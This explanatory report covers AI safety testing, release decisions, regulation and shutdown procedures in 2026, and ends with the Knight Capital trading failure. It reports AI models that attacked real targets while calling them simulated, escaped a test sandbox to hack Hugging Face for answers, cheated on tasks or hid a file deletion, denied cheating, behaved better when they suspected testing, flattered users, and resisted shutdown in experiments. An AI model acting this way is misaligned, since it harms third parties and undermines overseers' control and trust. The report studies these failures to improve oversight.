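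In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

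The advice is sound because a model in ordinary use could make the same mistake about a real person. Evaluators should therefore count bad behaviour in a test almost fully against a model, and give less weight to good behaviour if the model suspected it was being tested.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better after the July incident because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test could be due to either or both, so it may not mean that newer models are safer.

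More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test. But realism also carries risk, because AISI had provided internet access to match what real attackers have, and the model used that access against real people. Testers therefore need an environment that looks real but is closed off. Developers could also publish separate failure rates for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. Similar rates across thousands of runs would make the model's good behaviour much more convincing, although suspicion that the tools cannot detect would remain a problem.

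### Gray Swan's test of cheating agents

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from their developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 to give buyers results they can compare across companies. Its 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, include one for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the job. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

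*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The final score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

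| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer should check the score for the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be an accident of scoring. Small gaps near the top mean less, because 25 scenarios cover only a small part of the work that agents do.

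The average also doesn't show which scenarios the agent cheats in. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could keep the first agent away from one kind of task, but would have to supervise the second on every kind.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but prevents outsiders from checking whether every supposed shortcut was really cheating. The tasks are ordinary, so a score of 0.8% does not show how the agent would behave if an attacker tried to corrupt it. An agent that recognises the test may also cheat less during it than in actual use.

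Other tasks can give very different results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI ran that test in July or earlier, before the best models in Gray Swan's table came out, so some of the difference may be real progress.

Developers also cite Gray Swan's results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Yet Mythos 5 was the model that attacked a real software project in AISI's test. The two results are compatible because resisting someone else's instructions is a different skill from staying within the limits of a task.

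### Fixes and delayed releases

The clearest case of a delayed release is the first Claude Mythos model. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic initially withheld it from the public because it could find previously unknown flaws in essentially all major software. He compares this with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, but considers Anthropic's decision better founded because it responded to a specific danger rather than a general worry. The tests that mattered here measured what the model could do for an attacker, and did not have to show that it would misbehave by itself.

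Evidence also suggests that testing improves safeguards. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The testing probably contributed to the improvement, though companies were also working on safeguards for their own reasons.

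A safeguard that takes several hours to break will deter a casual user but not a determined criminal, and AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. A developer that required unbreakable safeguards would therefore never release a model. The practical aim is to make attacks slow and expensive enough for other defences, such as account monitoring, to catch the attacker.

Developers can also take precautions without finding a particular flaw. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, but temporarily gave its cyber filters a wider safety margin because of the model's abilities. The filters also block some harmless requests, which the company said it was working to reduce.

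Testing does not always lead to a fix before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards but had not eliminated them.

In response to the incidents, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring each run and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A few weeks' delay is worth accepting to avoid attacking third parties, but during a pause, developers may release models that the institute has not fully tested.

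System cards would be better evidence that testing prevents problems if developers published when testers found each serious flaw, what engineers changed, and how often the same attack worked afterwards. For flaws too dangerous to describe, developers could publish only the numbers. If testers found 40 serious flaws and engineers fixed 31 before launch, for example, readers could compare the nine that the company chose to leave unfixed with the problems users reported in the following months.

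## Release approval and outside review at AI companies

After testers report their results on the most capable US models, the company that built each model decides whether the remaining flaws are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that explains how they make this decision.

All three frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe abilities, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon, that could help cause a catastrophe. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards or a convincing argument that the risk is low. The frameworks cover only severe risks of this kind, so a model can satisfy them and still give bad medical advice.

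### Who can refuse a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Every three to six months, staff write a risk report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

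Anthropic can release a new model before its next risk report is due. If the model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of model capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI must not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Staff report on the model's capabilities and, separately, on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews both reports and recommends a decision, which the company's top management can accept or reject.

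The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the framework allows it. None of the other bodies described here has such a clear power to overrule managers who want to launch.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for a model that reaches a threshold. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework does not name an official who makes the final decision, so outsiders would not know whom to hold responsible for a bad one.

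| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Risk report with internal criticism | Capabilities report and safeguards report | Safety case |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body |
| Board's role | Learns of the decision; must approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks | Committee oversees decisions and can halt a release | No specific role |
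| Allowance for competitors | Does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them | Notes that some safeguards achieve much less unless others adopt them |

The last row matters because a company under commercial pressure can usually point to a less careful rival. OpenAI can use its exception only if it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 95%. OpenAI could argue for lowering its figure to 96%. If the rival then fell to 90%, OpenAI could argue for 91% and still be more protective than the rival.

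Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also highlights this condition.

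Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The first situation will be rare as long as OpenAI and Google are also developing frontier models, and a single careless competitor rules out the second.

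### Astra and the dangers before release

In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its new model Astra under its framework after early tests suggested that the model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and has since put Astra on sale.

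A threshold can therefore have consequences. But the most serious harm that summer, the breach of Hugging Face, came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so a perfect release decision would not have prevented it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, explains that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

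OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites the breach and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

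OpenAI also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would require an approval decision at the point where the Hugging Face model needed one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

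### The GPT-4o update

The frameworks would not have caught a different kind of failure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users to a harmful degree. It could reinforce their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control.

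Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They discussed its tone and style but did not identify flattery as the problem, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided to give the users' positive reactions more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

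The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured what users liked, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. The test also measured an average, which can hide rare but serious harms. Suppose 55% of 10,000 users prefer the new version, and it persuades one user in 2,000 to stop taking a needed medicine. The preference would be easy to detect, at ten standard errors from an even split, but the five dangerous conversations would hardly change any average.

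The update finished reaching users on 25 April. OpenAI monitored its use for the next two days, and on Sunday night changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Withdrawing the update quickly limited the damage, although ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI then began requiring staff to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even if nobody can measure the problem precisely and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also promised to add a test phase for volunteers and new tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates more clearly.

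The new rules address the actual mistake by letting testers object without a number. But the company's own managers still decide whether an objection is serious enough, and they can go ahead despite it, as JPMorgan's risk committee did. OpenAI could make it harder to ignore its testers by requiring the person who approves a launch to answer each objection in writing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

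An outside reviewer has less reason than a company's managers to favour a launch, but depends on the company for information. The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's models and risk reports under quite different terms:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could edit; METR approved the final version |
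| 20 October | August risk report, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| 5 November | August risk report and the speed of AI research | Internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, forecasts, and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) gives the terms for September, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives those for October. The November work was much deeper and concerned the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that new threats appear faster than people can prepare for them.

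Under its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for this danger crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9²). This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

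In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted report that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. From figures in that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

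The public wording was literally true of the central estimate, but it made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic's own figures suggested. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly gain into a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. In the policy's example, this uncertainty would mean a yearly gain of anywhere from about 17 to 729.

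In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

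Readers cannot check much of the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their own research, which is a legitimate concern. METR could report this because it had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

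### What a reviewer can achieve without a veto

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its assessment. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

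Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic could argue that its announcement about future models does not yet trigger this requirement for current ones. It should settle the question in its next risk report.

METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but the timing does not prove it, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. METR did not stop the release of Mythos 5.2 and had no power to do so.

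Until November, the public had only Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Investors, lawmakers and competing evaluators then learned that METR, which had access to internal data, disagreed with the impression this phrase gave. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz backed a call for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

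Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, AI evaluators are not backed by a regulator, so their findings have little direct effect unless a government, a board or a large customer acts on them. The findings may still influence employees, and Anthropic has made this more likely by promising to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff and to protect those who report breaches of the policy.

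Earlier outside review would also help. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust review the report, but that would still be after the executives' decision. If the executives had to read the reviewer's objections before deciding, a reviewer without a veto could still change their minds.

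Reviewers must also be willing to lose access, because one who publishes a harsh review risks getting ten days with the next model instead of a month inside the company. Anthropic requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and not to depend entirely on such work, and the Trust must approve the company's choice. These conditions are better than those New York sets for bias auditors, but they do not remove that risk.

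### Government review under Executive Order 14409

The US government can also examine models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a voluntary review window of up to 30 days. Officials finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by October.

Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and government specialists can use classified information about how real attackers work. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell which models officials examine, how they test them or what they do when a test goes badly, so even a fair and competent review would give the public little reassurance.

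Under the order, officials cannot forbid a release as a licensing authority could. A developer can skip the review window or release a model that officials dislike. Voluntary review has already missed some models in Britain, where Anthropic kept the Mythos model before 5.2 out of the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests.

Critics who see the order as a form of licensing can reply that "voluntary" means less when the government is also a major customer and controls exports. A company that hopes to win a defence contract may feel unable to refuse, and may delay a release if officials seem unhappy. That pressure could be worse than an open licence in one respect, because a company that is refused a licence normally receives reasons and can challenge them in court, but it cannot easily appeal against informal pressure. Publishing the framework, with a promise not to penalise companies that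 decline, would answer much of this criticism.

The administration again relied on cooperation in September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, takes the terms to mean that the companies should press ahead and police themselves.

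### What the law requires before release

State and EU laws already impose some duties on developers of frontier models, and three proposals in Congress would add more. The details of those proposals come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Rule | Main duty before or at release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new frontier model | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
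| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | None; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Judge that the risks are acceptable; prepare a model report for the EU's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
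| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain government approval for advanced models | Government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Accept government evaluators inside the company | Government could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

SB 53's full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing. For each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played. They must also summarise the risks from using models internally and send those summaries to the state. The law does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

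Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal obligations. The company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. It can also keep this legal document separate from its more ambitious safety policy, so it might break that policy without breaking the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves a similar purpose alongside its Preparedness Framework.

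New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it agreed on with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and moved closer to California's law. New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They normally also need independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office does not approve the model report before release, and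 in some cases it may receive the full report up to 15 business days after release.

The EU code seems to have changed what companies assess. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for all four of the code's risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit the code and California's law. It is unclear how much the extra assessment has changed the models.

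All three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely more on finding and blocking dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which also covers liability, would apply to models that companies use only internally, a gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. That bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the proposals had become law by 4 December.

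### The argument over who should decide

Companies know their own models best, and they can change their rules faster than a legislature can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A statute written in February could have locked in a poor definition of automated research for years. A new regulator might spend months hiring people able to judge a safety case while hospitals and security teams waited for models that could help them.

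The speed of those revisions also worries critics. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July, shortly before it reported in August that it had not reached the threshold. The July version excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. The exclusion is reasonable because a constant pace is not a runaway one, and Anthropic later found that it had met the narrower definition anyway. But a company that can redefine a threshold as it gets close has more freedom than a bank or factory that has to meet a limit set by someone else.

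Anthropic's main argument for keeping some freedom to decide for itself is that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe. Companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it, and it provides no way to tell whether a company is applying it honestly. It supports common rules better than it supports leaving the choice to each company.

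Anthropic largely accepts this. Its policy says that outside bodies governing all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of AI development. He still opposes stopping development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

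Critics also doubt that safety staff inside a company can resist commercial pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, and a company could weaken its safety team without changing the text of its framework.

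*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a legal order, even at a commercial cost. However, it came three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic can decide on its own to end it.

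A regulator could provide a useful check by letting companies decide on ordinary releases and requiring outside agreement only when a model crosses one of the highest thresholds, as Astra did in cybersecurity. To keep a slow regulator from blocking a useful model indefinitely, the law could allow release after 60 days unless officials gave written reasons for refusing. The company could appeal a refusal, but it could not release the model in the meantime. The regulator would also need access to internal test results, because otherwise a company could avoid review by deciding that its model fell just short of the threshold.

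## Shutdown mechanisms: Knight Capital and after

An organisation may have to stop a system it has already approved, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. It therefore needs a shutdown mechanism, which consists of the technical means, the authority and a rehearsed procedure for stopping the system and moving its work to a safe fallback. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such procedure on 1 August 2012 and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

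Knight's automated trading software followed rules that programmers had written, whereas an AI model learns from data. But the software acted much faster than people could check, and staff could not work out why it was malfunctioning. Both can be true of an AI agent that pays refunds or changes medical records. Finding the fault may be harder with AI, because there may be no faulty line of code to remove. With either system, staff need to be able to stop it before they understand what is wrong.

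### The morning of 1 August

The fullest account of the Knight Capital case is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading firms. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

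The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to tell it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In 2012 its programmers reused Power Peg's old software switch to turn on the new code.

Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

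At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight could have used the emails to find the mistake before it lost any money, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending small orders for each customer's order, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

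Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

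Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was an understandable guess, because the new code was the most recent change, but it left those servers with the old code, so the switch now started Power Peg on them too.

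Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its trading also disrupted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

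Knight put its trading loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, but Fortune (2012) reported that customers were still staying away. Knight merged with another trading firm the following July.

### How delay turns into loss

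A simple formula shows how much harm a faulty system can do before someone stops it:

exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Knight's average rate was $460 million ÷ 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a faster stop would have had these results:

| Total time to stop | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
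| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | – |

These figures are rough because Knight's loss came from the positions it had built up and did not grow evenly. The failed repair also increased the rate of loss. If one server misbehaved for 20 minutes and all eight for the other 25, each losing money equally fast, the first server would have lost about $2 million a minute, and stopping trading within five minutes would have limited the loss to about $10 million. A fast stop may therefore have saved even more than the average rate suggests.

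The formula also shows which delay to shorten. Knight's staff saw the problem almost at once, so most of their delay came from deciding what to do and stopping the orders. With slower systems, most of the delay usually comes before anyone notices the problem. Suppose the invented bank's loan model approves forged applications that cost $80,000 a day. The bank takes 30 days to notice, one day to decide and ten minutes to switch the model off, so it loses about $2.5 million. Noticing in 15 days would save $1.2 million, while switching the model off faster would save almost nothing.

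### The rules for automated trading

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A firm with direct access to the exchanges must have controls that block orders above a pre-set credit or capital limit, as well as duplicate or clearly mistaken orders. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

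Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an honest drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. Better wording would not have saved Knight, because its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They never considered what would happen if SMARS went wrong.

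Knight had the technical ability to build the missing control. One of its trading groups had software that automatically stopped certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not connected SMARS to anything similar.

The EU's rules for algorithmic traders, which have applied since January 2018, are more explicit about shutdown. A firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also test its algorithms away from the live market, set limits on their first live use and stress-test its systems every year. A person designated by senior managers must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

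Kill functionality alone would not have helped Knight much. Most of its orders turned into trades very quickly, and cancelling the rest would not have reversed those trades or stopped Power Peg from sending more orders. Knight also needed to cut SMARS off from the market. Both the US and the EU require limits on orders before they reach the market, which address this failure more directly.

It is hard to tell how many failures these rules have prevented, because they applied to all covered firms at around the same time, leaving no comparable group without them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). That is under 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the penalty probably added little to firms' existing incentive to avoid such a failure.

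Such controls partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A sensible limit would have blocked the whole order. UK regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

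### What a tested shutdown needs

A written policy is not enough in an emergency. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, says an organisation needs "clear ownership, defined escalation paths, decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures".

The shop needs a trigger so that staff don't have to argue about whether a situation is serious enough to stop the agent. If refunds have never exceeded $8,000 an hour, the shop could have the agent stop automatically at $20,000. Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, or set a firm-wide limit on its positions. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a $500 million limit would have stopped SMARS in about three and a half minutes, at a cost of roughly $35 million.

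A sensitive trigger will sometimes stop a healthy system. If five false alarms a year cost a trading firm $50,000 each, the trigger costs $250,000 a year. It is worth that if it would save $400 million in a disaster and the yearly chance of one is more than about 1 in 1,600. The shop has much less to lose, so the same number of false alarms could cost it more than the trigger saves.

Some faults will not set off the trigger, such as when the agent pays normal amounts to the wrong people. The shop therefore needs a named person on every shift who can stop the agent without asking anyone. This person will hesitate if the shop punishes mistaken stops, since the disruption from a stop is obvious and the harm it prevented may not be. The shop should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time.

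Next, someone has to revoke the agent's access. Closing the chat window may leave refunds waiting in a queue, much as the invented bank's payment system kept paying out loans after staff switched off the model. The shop should be able to block the agent's payment credentials, cancel its queued tasks and stop any other agents it has started. These controls should work without the model's cooperation, because some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

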